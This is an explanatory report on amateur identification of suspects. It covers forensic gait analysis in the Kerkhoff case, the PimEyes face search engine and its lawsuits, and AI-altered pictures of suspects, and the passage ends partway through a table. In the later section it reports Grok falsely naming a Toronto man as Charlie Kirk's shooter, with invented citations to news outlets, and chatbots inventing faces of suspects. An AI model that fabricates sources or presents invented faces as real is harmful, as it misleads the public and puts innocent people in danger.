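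In the most relevant study, seven analysts with at least five years' experience viewed security footage of a target and five suspects, all in identical clothes. They correctly judged whether a suspect's gait was compatible with the target's in 71 percent of cases. In another study, 14 experienced observers used a standard checklist to describe the walks of computer-generated figures, and 75 percent of their descriptions were correct. Descriptions of the same figure agreed about 80 percent of the time when one observer repeated the task and about 73 percent of the time between observers. These figures are better than guesswork, but the reviewers' conclusion that trained observers are highly accurate seems generous. If the first group's 29 percent error rate applied equally to innocent people, the analysts would find 290 of every 1,000 innocent walkers compatible with the target.

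Studies that measured joint angles had mixed results. A study of 21 people found high recognition rates, but the volunteers walked at a fixed speed in a laboratory. Another study filmed eight people barefoot, in sports shoes, in combat boots, in a full-face helmet and when tired, and found that each person's gait changed with the conditions. It suggested that gait would be more useful for ruling people out than for picking one person out. Conditions differ more than this when a person with a backpack at night is compared with an officer on duty the next day or a goalkeeper on a soccer field.

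*How Reliable Is Forensic Gait Analysis?*, published in The Debrief before the FBI arrested anyone, applied the review by Castro-Méndez and colleagues to the Blaze article. Without dismissing the match outright, it concluded that gait evidence can support other evidence but cannot justify an accusation by itself, and that nobody could assess the work of an unnamed analyst. However, the review left out studies that used advanced software or artificial intelligence, so its results apply to human experts and are of little use for judging the program that produced the 94 percent figure.

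Automated gait recognition is a separate field, whose programs learn to tell walkers apart from video and may not use anatomy at all. *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* describes these programs as promising, but lists footwear, clothing, walking surface, speed, fatigue, injury and mood among the things that change a person's gait. Researchers still need to show that gait is distinctive and stable enough for courts to rely on. *A comprehensive review of gait analysis using deep learning approaches* calls for tests under realistic conditions with measured error rates. The Blaze article gives no such test results, and nobody else can supply them without the program's name.

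### How the accusation gathered support

Blaze News told its readers that several intelligence sources had confirmed its findings, by its own account after looking at the results of the gait study. Two other people who knew about gait analysis had watched the same video comparison and agreed with it. None of these people added any evidence of their own. Baker and Hanneman also wrote that officers appeared to be watching Kerkhoff's home the night before publication. They had asked the Capitol Police, the FBI and the Justice Department for comment, but mentioned no request to Kerkhoff.

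Official interest in Kerkhoff seems to have come from the Blaze. According to The Bulwark's *Lawsuit* (2026), Kerkhoff says in her complaint that Baker gave his theory to staff of Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, before he published it. CBS News reported that Gabbard's office then drafted a memo naming Kerkhoff as a possible suspect. On 5 November Baker began hinting at his findings on a podcast. The next day two FBI agents met Kerkhoff at her new employer, the CIA, and told her they were looking into "online chatter" that she was the bomber. The CIA put her on leave.

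Kerkhoff says the agents asked to look for a pair of shoes at the house she shared with her boyfriend, but a convoy of FBI vehicles arrived, including a bomb-disposal truck, with a helicopter overhead. Agents in tactical gear, with guns drawn, searched the rooms with bomb-sniffing dogs and threw the couple's belongings on the floor. She then took a polygraph test at an FBI office and left in the early hours of 7 November. The article appeared the following day, and the couple hid at home in fear for their lives. These details come from her complaint, and the FBI has declined to comment.

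According to Kerkhoff's complaint, the Blaze's reporters caused the investigation and then cited it as independent support for their claim. The police email behind the New York Post's front page about the Boston bombing may have been circular in the same way. A reader who sees that a reporter, an intelligence source and the FBI are all interested in one person will count three reasons for suspicion, but in Kerkhoff's case there seems to have been only one, the way she walks.

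The FBI search also shows the limits of the Sedition Hunters' rule. A private tip avoids a public accusation, but investigators can also overreact to a weak tip, particularly when it reaches them through senior officials. The FBI searched Kerkhoff's home before any article named her, and she says an FBI official at the scene told her the orders had come from "higher up."

Agents could have checked her alibi first. According to her complaint, she showed prosecutors a video of herself playing with her dog while the bomber was planting the bombs, and she returned to the CIA a few weeks later.

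### The retraction and the two court cases

On 4 December 2025 the FBI arrested Brian Cole Jr., a 30-year-old from Woodbridge, Virginia, and Blaze News retracted its article shortly afterwards. In the retraction, which Law & Crime's *Fired 'investigative reporter' behind 'made up' Jan. 6 bombshell* reprints, Blaze News gave the arrest as the reason. It maintained that the reporting had met professional standards and that the sources stood by their information, and it did not mention any fault in the gait comparison.

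Kerkhoff sued in April 2026, as the Washington Examiner's *Ex-Capitol Police officer sues Blaze* (2026) reported on 21 April. Blaze News' *Former Capitol Police Officer Shauni Kerkhoff files lawsuit against Blaze Media* (2026) lists the defendants as Blaze Media, Baker, Hanneman and a new publication the two men had started. The complaint contains six counts of defamation, four against Blaze Media, and leaves the amount of damages to be decided at trial. Blaze Media had fired Baker earlier that month. He and Hanneman stand by their story and have raised money by claiming that Blaze Media censored them.

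Blaze Media's lawyer, Michael Grygiel, calls the suit meritless. He argues that the article was valid reporting on a matter of public concern, protected by the First Amendment and by a Virginia law against suits that aim to silence speech. He also points to court filings in which Cole's lawyers claim that the FBI made Kerkhoff a person of interest on 7 November and that she had failed the polygraph. Her complaint does not give the polygraph result.

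This defence adds little evidence against her. If the Blaze's theory prompted the FBI's interest in her, that interest cannot corroborate the theory. A failed polygraph would at least be new evidence, but a polygraph measures signs of stress such as pulse and breathing, and Kerkhoff took hers hours after armed agents had searched her home. The claims could still matter in court, which may consider what the reporters knew and believed when they published, as well as whether they were right. The case is before Judge Rossie Alston in the federal court for eastern Virginia. No ruling seems to have been reported by early December 2026.

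Cole's case has moved faster. Prosecutors say he confessed when the FBI questioned him after his arrest. According to their memo to the court, he said somebody needed to "speak up" for people who believed the 2020 election was stolen (Michigan Public, 2025). Prosecutors also cited physical evidence in the memo, including bomb-making components. A grand jury has indicted him on four counts, including attempting to use weapons of mass destruction. He has pleaded not guilty to all four, according to the Washington Examiner's *Alleged Jan. 6 pipe bomber Brian Cole Jr.'s trial set for February*.

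Cole's lawyers first argued that Trump's pardon of the rioters covered him. Judge Amir Ali rejected that argument in July 2026 because the pardon applied only to people already convicted, according to Associated Press' *Judge sets February trial for man charged with planting pipe bombs* (2026). In late September the defence asked the court to throw out Cole's statements to the FBI. Raw Story's *FBI kept alleged DC pipe bomber from judge until mental break* (2026) reports the defence's claim that agents kept him away from a judge until he broke down and confessed. Barlow's *Parents of accused Jan. 6 pipe bomber speak out* (2026) reports that the government has since alleged that he also confessed to his parents on a recorded line. The trial is due to start on 16 February 2027 and last about two weeks.

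The Bulwark reports that Cole's lawyers have cited Baker's refusal to back down as a reason to doubt that their client is the bomber. A jury could therefore hear about the accusation against Kerkhoff, which began when a reporter noticed a similar walk, even though it was retracted more than a year earlier.

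## PimEyes, a face search engine open to anyone

PimEyes, the face search engine that some of the January 6 volunteers used, is open to anyone with internet access. Clearview AI limits its similar engine to law enforcement, as ABC 17 News' *Anyone can use this powerful facial-recognition tool* points out, and Google decided against offering one.

### From a face to a web address

The user uploads up to five pictures of a face and agrees to the terms. Within seconds, PimEyes returns a grid of faces that its software rates as similar, with links to the pages where it found them. Free users get somewhat blurred previews and have to pay to open the links, according to Metz's 2022 CNN report, *She thought a dark moment in her past was forgotten*.

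The results do not include a name, so the user finds it by opening the pages. The owner, Giorgi Gobronidze, told Allyn (2023), in *'Too dangerous'*, "We don't identify people."

This last step can go wrong even when the faces match. In 2020 PimEyes displayed a testimonial from a customer called Alister Richards, with a photograph. For *A Polish company is abolishing our anonymity*, Laufer and Meineck ran the photograph through PimEyes and found the same person on several other sites, praising a different product under a different name on each. PimEyes' founders admitted that the photograph did not show the customer. Anyone trying to identify the person from these results would have found several names, probably all false.

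How PimEyes compares faces is disputed. Gobronidze told Biometric Update (*Pimeyes' new tool will be able to search billions of faces*, 2025) that it compares pictures by features such as shapes, colour, contrast and focal length, not by biometric matching. This is hard to believe. A 2021 Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the AI Incident Database, describes a German man who searched with a 17-year-old photograph of himself drinking beer on a train and got a recent YouTube video, though two such pictures have little in common except the face. PimEyes also advertises "advanced face recognition technology." It has a legal reason to deny using biometrics, because European law gives biometric data special protection.

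### Owners, prices and size

Two Polish programmers, Łukasz Kowalczyk and Denis Tatina, launched PimEyes in 2017 as a hobby project. In 2020 the brand moved to a Seychelles company whose owner stayed anonymous. Gobronidze, a Georgian academic who had met the founders while lecturing in Poland, bought PimEyes in December 2021 through a company he registered in Dubai, according to The New York Times' *A face search engine anyone can use is alarmingly accurate* (2022). He runs it with about 12 people.

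In 2020 a subscription cost between 16 and 23 euros a month, and PimEyes said it had about 350 premium subscribers. By 2022 Gobronidze put the number in the tens of thousands. Köver (2026) reported in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* that in October 2026 a subscription allowing 75 searches a day cost 32.90 euros a month in Germany. More expensive plans allow 125 searches a day or an unlimited number.

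The gallery has grown about a hundredfold since 2018, if the company's own figures are right. The figures count different things, so the comparison is only approximate.

| Date | Size of the index, according to PimEyes |
|---|---|
| 2018 | More than 100 million faces |
| 2019 | 500 million faces |
| April 2020 | 900 million faces |
| 2025 | 3.5 billion "photographic indexes" |
| August 2026 | More than 10 billion images |

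The last figure comes from PimEyes' home page, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*. The company claims more than 500,000 users in one place on the page and millions in another. Neither number measures how many searches people run in a day.

### How often the results are right

PimEyes advertises two accuracy rates on that page, 99.5 percent and 98 percent, without explaining beside either what it measures. They cannot be the accuracy of single comparisons, because if the software wrongly matched 0.5 percent of pairs of different people, a search of ten billion pictures would return 50 million wrong ones.

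In 2020, Laufer and Meineck ran the largest independent test of PimEyes to date. They took screenshots of all 94 members of the German parliament who spoke on one day, many of them at an angle to the camera, and shrank each head to the size of a stamp. PimEyes returned more than 2,500 links in under five minutes. For 93 of the politicians, at least some of the links led to other pictures of the same person, and for the other one, every result was wrong.

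The New York Times searched for a dozen of its own journalists, with their consent, and PimEyes found pictures of all of them, even from search photos that showed them in sunglasses or a mask, or with their face turned away. Most of the matches were correct. A reporter who tried the site with a webcam picture got a dozen correct matches and "a bunch that were not me," according to Fortune's *After Clearview, more bad actors in A.I. facial recognition might show up* (2021).

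Politicians and journalists have many pictures online, so these tests show how well PimEyes finds people who are in its gallery, but not what it returns for people who are absent from it. The only hint is an anonymous comment below Laufer and Meineck's article. The commenter had searched for several flatmates who rarely posted pictures of themselves, and all the results were wrong, though the faces looked very much like the flatmates. One comment is weak evidence, but a simple calculation supports it. Even at Rank One Computing's rate of one false match in about 160 million comparisons, a search of ten billion pictures would return about 60 wrong ones. These might show only a few different lookalikes, but they would outnumber the correct results for anyone with just two or three pictures on the web.

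### Strangers correctly identified

Many complaints about PimEyes concern correct results. On 4chan, an anonymous discussion site, PimEyes subscribers regularly offered to search for any face others posted. Aaron DeVera, a security researcher quoted in the Post investigation, said that almost all the pictures were of girls and women, and were copied from social media and dating profiles or shot secretly in public. In October 2020 a user posted a collage about a middle-school teacher that included her classroom, driver's licence, address and the outside of her house. It was not clear whether PimEyes had found all the pictures, or whether they all showed the same woman.

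One PimEyes user told The New York Times that he searched for the real names of actresses in pornographic films and for explicit pictures of his Facebook friends. Cher Scarlett, an American software engineer, searched PimEyes for her own face in February 2022 and found explicit pictures from 2005, when she was 19 and, by her account, was coerced into sexual acts on camera. She had not known they were online. She told the Times that she was glad to have found them first, because somebody else would have used them against her.

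Anyone could also search for pictures of children, according to a July 2022 investigation by The Intercept quoted in Pixel Envy's *A Profile of PimEyes, Which Performs Facial Recognition on Public Photos*. Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group, said PimEyes itself had labeled some of the results "potentially explicit."

### Look-alikes taken for the person

Wrong results can do a different kind of damage, because a stranger's picture may come from a pornographic site. When The New York Times searched for its female journalists, the incorrect matches often came from such sites. Some Twitter users complained that PimEyes had returned only porn actors who looked nothing like them. Scarlett's results mixed real pictures of her with pictures of Britney Spears and Jamie Lynn Spears, Britney's sister, and a search for Scarlett's daughter returned other children.

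The people who reported these mistakes could recognise them because they were searching for themselves, their relatives or consenting colleagues. An employer or a suspicious partner lacks that knowledge. Scarlett's case shows why a user can't safely dismiss explicit results as errors. She first thought that someone had edited her face onto another woman's body, but the pictures turned out to be real. Someone looking at the grid would have had an obvious reason to rule out Britney Spears, but not an unknown woman who resembled Scarlett.

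None of these accounts describes a third party who acted on a look-alike result. Such cases may be rare, or they may go unnoticed, since a job applicant rejected without explanation would not learn that the employer had run a search.

### The self-search rule

PimEyes says its service is "not intended for the surveillance of others," as quoted by Big Brother Watch. Its rules allow users to search only for their own faces or those of people who have consented. In practice, users only had to tick a box, which PimEyes added in 2020 after Laufer and Meineck sent it questions. Before that, PimEyes had suggested on its home page that users search for celebrities such as Oprah Winfrey, and its founders had invited users of their other site, Catfished, to find out more about a crush.

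PimEyes's products have never fitted the rule well. In 2020 premium customers could set alerts for up to 25 faces. PimEyes said the limit allowed for one person uploading several pictures, but a single alert already accepted several. The top plan now includes 500 alerts and unlimited searches, and PimEyes advertises a service for private investigators who need "high-volume data auditing."

Helen Nissenbaum, who studies privacy at Cornell University, told the Times that the rule was absurd unless searchers had to show identification. PimEyes asks for identification from people who want to be removed from its results. Gobronidze told Metz that he did not ask searchers for it because he did not want to build a large database of users' personal details.

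### Removing people from the results

Laufer and Meineck tested an early deletion form in June 2020. PimEyes confirmed by email that it had removed a picture of one of them, but the picture stayed in the results. The same happened to a banker in Frankfurt who tried to remove a picture of himself at an LGBT party.

Scarlett tried the later opt-out in mid-March 2022, sending PimEyes a picture of her younger self and a scan of her identity document. On 5 April, PimEyes told her that it had removed her results. On 19 May, Metz paid for a subscription and searched with Scarlett's permission. A recent picture produced 73 results, of which PimEyes showed two, both harmless. The 2005 picture that Scarlett had submitted to opt out produced numerous explicit images.

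Gobronidze explained that opting out does not block searches for a face. PimEyes removes the pictures that are highly similar to the submitted one at that moment, and its crawlers may later find the same pictures at new addresses. Removal is itself a face search, so a strict threshold leaves some of the person's pictures in the results, and a loose one removes pictures of other people. PimEyes could instead compare every photo used for a search with the faces of people who have opted out, and refuse the search if they match. It would then have to keep those people's face data permanently, and a strict threshold would still let some searches through.

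PimEyes also charged subscribers to exclude pictures from public results. In 2022 the plans that allowed this cost $89.99 to $299.99 a month, which Scarlett called extortion. Gobronidze pointed to a free deletion tool, which the site did not display prominently, and refunded one payment of $299.99.

### Blocking children, countries and accounts

In October 2023 PimEyes began using software that estimates age to block searches for children. Gobronidze said that it worked well for children under 14 but less well for teenagers. Slashdot's *Face Search Engine PimEyes Blocks Searches of Children's Faces* describes a test by The New York Times with a childhood picture of the actresses Mary-Kate and Ashley Olsen. PimEyes blocked the search for the twin who faced the camera, but the search for the other, who was in profile, returned dozens of childhood pictures of her. Blocking a search does not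 remove the child's face from the gallery.

By 2023 PimEyes was blocking users in 27 countries, including Russia, China and Iran, because governments there might use it against protesters. The company also claims not to offer its service in Illinois, which has a strict biometric data law, according to *PimEyes and the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2024), a public warning from the Cook County State's Attorney, the prosecutor's office in Chicago. Blocking users in a place doesn't prevent searches for people who live there, so a user in Indiana can still upload the face of somebody in Chicago.

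PimEyes had also blocked more than 150 accounts by 2025, which it identified from their search patterns. In 2022 Gobronidze gave more than 1,000 searches in a day as an example of suspicious behaviour. Checking for that might catch someone building a database, but a stalker needs only a few searches and looks like any other customer. PimEyes promises to discard uploaded pictures after each search, which protects honest users but leaves the company with little evidence against those who misuse the service.

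### The case for keeping it open

Gobronidze argues that governments and large companies would use face recognition to control people if nobody else had it, and that PimEyes only reveals pictures that others have already published. For victims of image-based abuse, a search is the first step towards getting a picture taken down. PimEyes told Biometric Update that it had handled nearly 582,000 takedown requests in 2025 by the time of the interview, and that 58 percent had succeeded. It also works with organisations that fight revenge porn and trafficking, and Biometric Update confirmed two such partnerships. A technology executive told the Times that he used PimEyes to identify people who harassed him on Twitter under false names but with real photographs.

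Not every victim agrees. A man whose wife's nude pictures had spread without her consent told Laufer and Meineck that PimEyes was a catastrophe. His test search had found 61 of the pictures, and he saw little use in finding them when he could not fully remove them.

Investigators have had clear successes with PimEyes. British detectives uploaded a mugshot of Richard Burrows, a child abuser who had been on the run for more than 27 years, and found a photo of him at his retirement party in Thailand. A court convicted him in 2025. In 2024 the research group Bellingcat found pictures of Daniela Klette, a fugitive member of the German terrorist group Red Army Faction, at capoeira events in Berlin. In both cases the gallery contained photos of the person, and investigators had other ways to check the match.

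In 2025 activists also used PimEyes to name masked US immigration agents, arguing that officials who use force in public should not be anonymous. AI software first filled in the hidden part of the face, so the image they searched with was partly a guess.

People could still search for their stolen pictures or an impostor's profile if PimEyes made them prove their identity first. The searches for Burrows, Klette, the January 6 rioters and the immigration agents all broke the self-search rule, and enforcing it would have prevented them. Gobronidze has said he approves of journalists' searches and of the January 6 identifications. He therefore wants some users to break the rule, but PimEyes has no reliable way to tell them from stalkers.

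### Rival engines and camera glasses

Some competitors don't limit users to searching for their own faces. FaceCheck.ID's *Reverse Image Search* invites users to "find anyone online" and compares faces with mugshots, sex offender registers and news pictures of suspects. FaceSearch's *Find where your face appears online* offers similar sources and two free searches, with prices from $5 a week after that. Look-alike matches are more dangerous when the database contains offenders. An innocent person is normally not among them, so any match is false and links that person to someone else's criminal record.

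Users of these sites also put their own data at risk. The lookup service ClarityCheck had promised a "private and secure" search, but in August 2026 a researcher found 9 million of its pictures in an open database (Arntz, 2026, *9 million images of people's faces exposed by reverse lookup service*). The 450 gigabytes of files had no password, and the site's code contained their address (Bada, 2026, *9 millions de photos exposées*).

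In 2021, an anonymous developer told The Washington Post that freely available software could already imitate much of what PimEyes does. He had used such tools to extract faces from more than 40,000 videos on the social network Parler. He thought it impossible to stop people from collecting pictures and building their own search engines.

In 2024 two Harvard students connected Meta's camera glasses to face search engines. Their system captured a passer-by's face and found a name, phone number, home address and relatives in under two minutes. They wanted to warn people about the risk, but within a month PimEyes received 53 enquiries from people who wanted to connect their own software to it, compared with seven in the whole previous year. In most cases a user must still decide to photograph someone and upload the picture. Glasses remove that step, and the user may have less time to look at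 the other possible matches.

### Complaints and rulings

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, forbids companies to process biometric data to identify people without explicit consent or another narrow justification. PimEyes' founders argued that the law did not apply to their site because it attached no names to faces. The German authorities have not accepted this argument, but none has stopped the site.

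Matthias Marx, a member of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, complained to Hamburg's data protection authority in July 2020. In November 2025 the authority concluded that PimEyes had acted unlawfully and should have answered his request for access and deletion. According to *No action taken against PimEyes* by noyb, an Austrian privacy group, the authority sent the company a letter and closed the case because PimEyes appeared to be in Dubai and did not reply. PimEyes had by then also claimed addresses in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize. Marx sued the authority with noyb's help on 30 April 2026 to make it reconsider. noyb argues that the authority could freeze the company's money in Europe, order its service providers to delete data or act against Gobronidze himself. The data protection authority of another German state, Baden-Württemberg, began its own proceedings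 in 2021 and told Biometric Update in 2025 that they were on hold.

Regulators have been tougher on Clearview AI. Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined it a total of 70.5 million euros, according to PPC Land's *noyb sues Hamburg DPA as PimEyes keeps scanning faces unhindered*.

Britain has also treated the two companies differently. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022. Clearview won its first appeal, but a higher tribunal ruled largely for the ICO in October 2025. In December the tribunal allowed Clearview to take the case to the Court of Appeal (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). Big Brother Watch complained about PimEyes in November 2022. The ICO closed that case on 23 March 2023 with no formal investigation or further action, according to its reply to a freedom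 of information request (ICO, *IC-228371-K0N0*, 2023). The ICO refused to release its reasons because another authority was still investigating, and it turned down a similar request in December 2025 (ICO, *IC-451044-S1W9*, 2025).

In Illinois, the Biometric Information Privacy Act lets residents sue companies that collect their face data without consent. The United States has no federal law on the subject. Five Illinois residents filed a class action under the act in May 2023 against Gobronidze, the founders and several connected companies, according to Madison Record's *Illinois residents allege facial image search engine violates BIPA* (2023). No ruling seems to have been widely reported since.

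The European Union's AI Act goes further than the GDPR. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or security cameras. The ban applies to building the gallery, not to the encoder. Köver calls it tailor-made for PimEyes, but Germany did not make the Federal Network Agency responsible for enforcing it until the summer of 2026. By October the agency had received one complaint about PimEyes and would not say whether it was investigating. It could open a case without a complaint, but would first have to decide whether the ban covers PimEyes.

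In April 2026 the German cabinet proposed laws that would let the federal police and the migration office search for faces in public pictures online, according to Biometric Update's *German govt retries pitch to let police use facial recognition*. More than a dozen civil society groups objected that the authorities might then hire Clearview AI or PimEyes to run the searches.

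## AI-altered pictures of suspects, 2025 and 2026

A face search needs a picture of the face, but pictures of suspects are often blurred or show them in sunglasses or a mask. The activists who named masked immigration agents in 2025 used AI software to draw the hidden part of the face. Social media users did much the same after two killings, in September 2025 and January 2026. They mostly used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users publicly on X, formerly Twitter.

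### Two wrong names in the Kirk case

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a prominent conservative activist, at Utah Valley University. Police took two people into custody and later released both. The FBI did not publish pictures of the person it was looking for until the next day, but footage of one of the detained men was already online.

Some users thought he looked like Michael Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto. The rumour apparently began with an X account called Fox 11 Reno, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Canadian man falsely named as Charlie Kirk’s shooter on social media* (2025). The account imitated a Nevada television station, apparently to earn advertising money from visits to its website. Other users repeated the claim and cited "Fox". One post, which called Mallinson the shooter and a registered Democrat, got nearly 3 million views.

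The claim was easy to check. Schenk (2025) pointed out in *Fact Check*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, that the detained man had a marked dimple in his chin and Mallinson did not. A LinkedIn profile with Mallinson's name and a similar picture listed his location as Toronto.

Some users asked Grok instead. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) reprints one reply that named Mallinson as the alleged suspect "based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News." None of the three had reported that. Grok takes some of its information from posts on X, so the fake station's name may have become Fox News in its reply, but that does not explain why it also cited CNN and The New York Times. In Boston, the rumour about Sunil Tripathi began to spread quickly when a Twitter user falsely claimed that the police had named him, whereas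 in Mallinson's case a chatbot made the false claim about sources.

Other Grok replies described the link to Mallinson as unconfirmed or discredited. CBS News found 10 Grok posts that named the wrong suspect. It also found that Google's AI-written search summary had described Hunter Kozak, the last person to ask Kirk a question, as the person the FBI was seeking. S. Shyam Sundar, who studies AI at Penn State University, told CBS that people tend to trust a machine more than a stranger online. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of one's own judgment.

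The other person accused, a 29-year-old transgender paralegal named Michaela, did not resemble the suspect and was in Washington State that day. McCarthy (2025), in *People misidentified as Charlie Kirk's shooter fear retaliation*, traced the error to a search on X. A user she did not know had posted about Kirk's visit to the university and had earlier shared one of her posts, so searches for that user also brought up Michaela's profile picture. Her bank transactions and phone location history confirmed where she had been, but by then several people had threatened to kill her.

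Mallinson reported the posts to the police and closed his social media accounts, which he had used as an advocate for patients with a rare form of arthritis. He told McCarthy, "It's my image, it's my name, but it's not me."

### Sharpened pictures of the real suspect

On 11 September the FBI released grainy security camera pictures of a person of interest in a cap and sunglasses. Only one showed his face from the front. X users asked Grok to enhance the pictures, and it produced clear portraits of a different man. In one, he looked much older. In another, he looked like Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president, according to PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter*.

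The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah posted one of the portraits, calling it a "much clearer image of the suspect," although it carried a Grok watermark. The office later edited the post to say the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced. DW's *Fact check* (2025) lists errors in the picture, including a wristwatch that the man in the FBI picture was not wearing, a meaningless symbol on the cap and a bystander in the wrong place. DW's staff made their own version with ChatGPT, and it also looked sharper than the original.

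An X account also posted a crisp video as if it came from the FBI. Miller (2025), in *Fact Check*, found that the man in it had a rounder face than the suspect and a different design on his shirt, and that his footsteps sounded like boots, though the suspect seemed to be wearing sneakers. The account admitted under its post that the video was AI-made, but argued that it helped enhance the real pictures.

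These portraits could have hindered the search, since a friend or relative who saw only the older man might not have recognised the suspect. No one has shown that this happened. Fact-checkers did document an effect after the arrest. On 12 September the authorities announced the arrest of Tyler Robinson, a 22-year-old from southern Utah, and released his mugshot. Users put it next to a Grok portrait and correctly pointed out that the nose, lips and chin differed. Some concluded that the FBI had the wrong man.

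Altered pictures had misled people this way before. After Will Smith slapped Chris Rock at the 2022 Academy Awards, viewers enlarged blurry screenshots with software that added what looked like a prosthetic to Rock's face. Some decided that he had worn a protective pad and that the slap was staged, according to Gizmodo.

### The masked agent in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026 an officer of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in her car in Minneapolis. Bystanders filmed him, but a mask covered the lower half of his face throughout. That day X users uploaded screenshots and asked Grok to remove the mask. Duke (2026), in *Fact Check*, quotes one user: "I asked Grok to remove his mask. This is what they came up with." Others shared the results as real photographs and asked who the man was. One such post got more than a million views.

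The name Steve Grove soon circulated with the picture. On the day of the shooting, a Facebook user posted the invented face, named Grove as the killer and gave the county prosecutor's phone number, according to Thompson (2026) in *Fact Check*.

Two men faced the accusation. One was Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri. He told PolitiFact that he had never been to Minnesota, and pointed out to a local newspaper that he had 20 inches of hair. He woke on 8 January to find his Facebook pages full of accusations, and he and his family received threats. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, reports that Meta then removed his personal account and quickly rejected his appeal.

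The other Steve Grove is the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, the main newspaper in Minneapolis. One post proposed finding his address and promised, "We will be his nightmare!" Thousands more posts followed, and some users accused the paper of covering up the truth and called for a boycott, according to Hillis (2026), in *False Identification of ICE Shooter as "Steve Grove" Targets Unrelated Individuals*.

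The Star Tribune published the officer's name, Jonathan Ross, on 8 January. Journalists found it through court records, without using his face. Kristi Noem, the Homeland Security secretary, had mentioned that a fleeing driver dragged the same officer the previous June. Her department confirmed that she meant an incident in nearby Bloomington, and the court records of that case named the injured officer, according to Fortune (2026). This clue fitted one officer and readers could check it in the court file, whereas many men could resemble a half-covered face.

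Users also misidentified the victim, without AI. Fox 21's *FACT FOCUS* (2026) describes a picture of a woman with pale pink hair that users shared as a picture of Good. The woman was Gabriela Szczepankiewicz, whose picture came first in a university's 2020 Facebook post about a poetry prize. Good had won the prize, but her picture came third. The captions were correct, so anyone who opened the post could have seen the mistake.

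### How the name Grove became attached

Nobody seems to have established where the name came from. Tuquero, Thompson and Fox 21 could not trace the first posts or the link to Grove, and MPR News also found the origin unclear in *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*.

One theory is that a face search produced the name. Renée DiResta, who researches disinformation, told the publisher that users had probably put the invented face through reverse image search, which wrongly returned his name. Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026) likewise reported that people appeared to be running the pictures through face recognition and getting false matches. The best evidence is that the gun-shop owner looks like the man in the invented picture. A face search is designed to find lookalikes, and it would have led to a page that named him.

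Gizmodo also suggested that the name may have come from the publisher, who is well known in Minneapolis. Users could then have searched for men called Steve Grove and found one who looked similar to the picture. The name is common enough for that to be possible. Both theories involve a coincidence, either that a face search returned a Missouri man with nearly the same name as a Minneapolis newspaper publisher, or that one of the men with that name resembled a picture Grok had made up.

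The Star Tribune blamed a "coordinated online disinformation campaign." Its statement included no evidence of coordination, and strangers copying each other's posts would look much the same.

A screenshot of the first search showing its time and results could settle the question, but none of these accounts includes one. Repeating the search now would prove little, because the invented face has appeared next to the name Grove on many pages since January. A search engine that has indexed those pages could return the name even if it had never matched the face to anyone.

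Any users who compared the gun-shop owner with the picture would have been reassured, because the two faces look alike. But Grok generated the lower half of the picture, so the likeness is weak evidence that he resembles the officer. Careful reviewers are normally the safeguard against a bad candidate list, but even they could approve this match.

### Why the software cannot recover a hidden face

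Software that enlarges a picture has to add pixels that the camera did not record. If a face in a security picture measures 32 by 24 pixels, it has 768 in all. A version measuring 1,024 by 768 has 786,432, so the software has to supply 1,023 pixels for each one the camera recorded. A great many different faces would shrink to the same 768 pixels, and it is impossible to tell from that picture alone which of them was in front of the camera.

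Given a blurred picture, an image model generates a face that commonly goes with such a blur in its training pictures, complete with pores, lips and eyelashes. The result looks convincing because the model has learned what faces in general look like. The user sees one sharp portrait and no sign that thousands of others would have fitted the blur equally well.

The same problem arises when a model fills in the face behind a mask. A masked man's eyes, forehead and build give some indication of his age and ancestry, so the model's guess at his jaw is better than chance, but they do not show whether he has a beard, a scar or a cleft chin. Tuquero found several versions of the Minneapolis picture in circulation, including one in which the man was smiling.

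Combining video frames can sometimes recover real detail, because each frame records the same face slightly differently. That would not have helped in Minneapolis, where no frame showed the officer's mouth or chin.

Chatbots are also poor at detecting pictures made by other chatbots. When Gizmodo's reporter asked Google's Gemini whether one of the unmasked pictures was AI-made, it said the picture was likely a real photograph. Gemini can check for an invisible watermark, but only Google's tools add it.

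### How close the invented faces come

Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters that no technique could accurately reconstruct the officer's half-covered face. He and his colleague Emily Cooper then tested this in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026), measuring whether faces that commercial AI tools had filled in still matched the real people.

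The researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on two sets of pictures. The first had 400 faces with the lower half removed. The second had photographs of 91 US senators wearing real masks, which are closer to what a user would upload. They ran Grok on only 80 of the 400 faces and on none of the senators, so the results for senators do not cover the tool that users turned to in Minneapolis.

Two face encoders that anyone can download, ArcFace and AdaFace, then compared the AI-unmasked pictures with real photographs. Pairs of ordinary pictures of the same person had a mean similarity score of 0.71, and pairs showing different people had a mean of 0.04. An AI-unmasked picture of a senator scored about 0.4 against a real photograph of the same senator.

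That is roughly halfway. Gizmodo had called an unmasked picture about as useful as a random photo from the internet, which was too harsh for the senators' pictures, since a random photo would score about 0.04. The tools kept or filled in much of what makes a face recognisable. Whether that is enough depends on the threshold. When Cooper and Farid set the threshold at a false match rate of 1 percent, ArcFace missed 8.1 percent of the true matches. At a rate of one in a million, it missed 52.3 percent.

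Too many strangers would also pass the first of these thresholds for it to be usable. The table applies both thresholds to a search, using the arithmetic for gallery size and assuming that the false match rates also hold for invented faces.

| False match rate | Chance of finding the right person, if present | Wrong matches among 500 people | Wrong matches among a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 91.9% | 5 | 10,000 |
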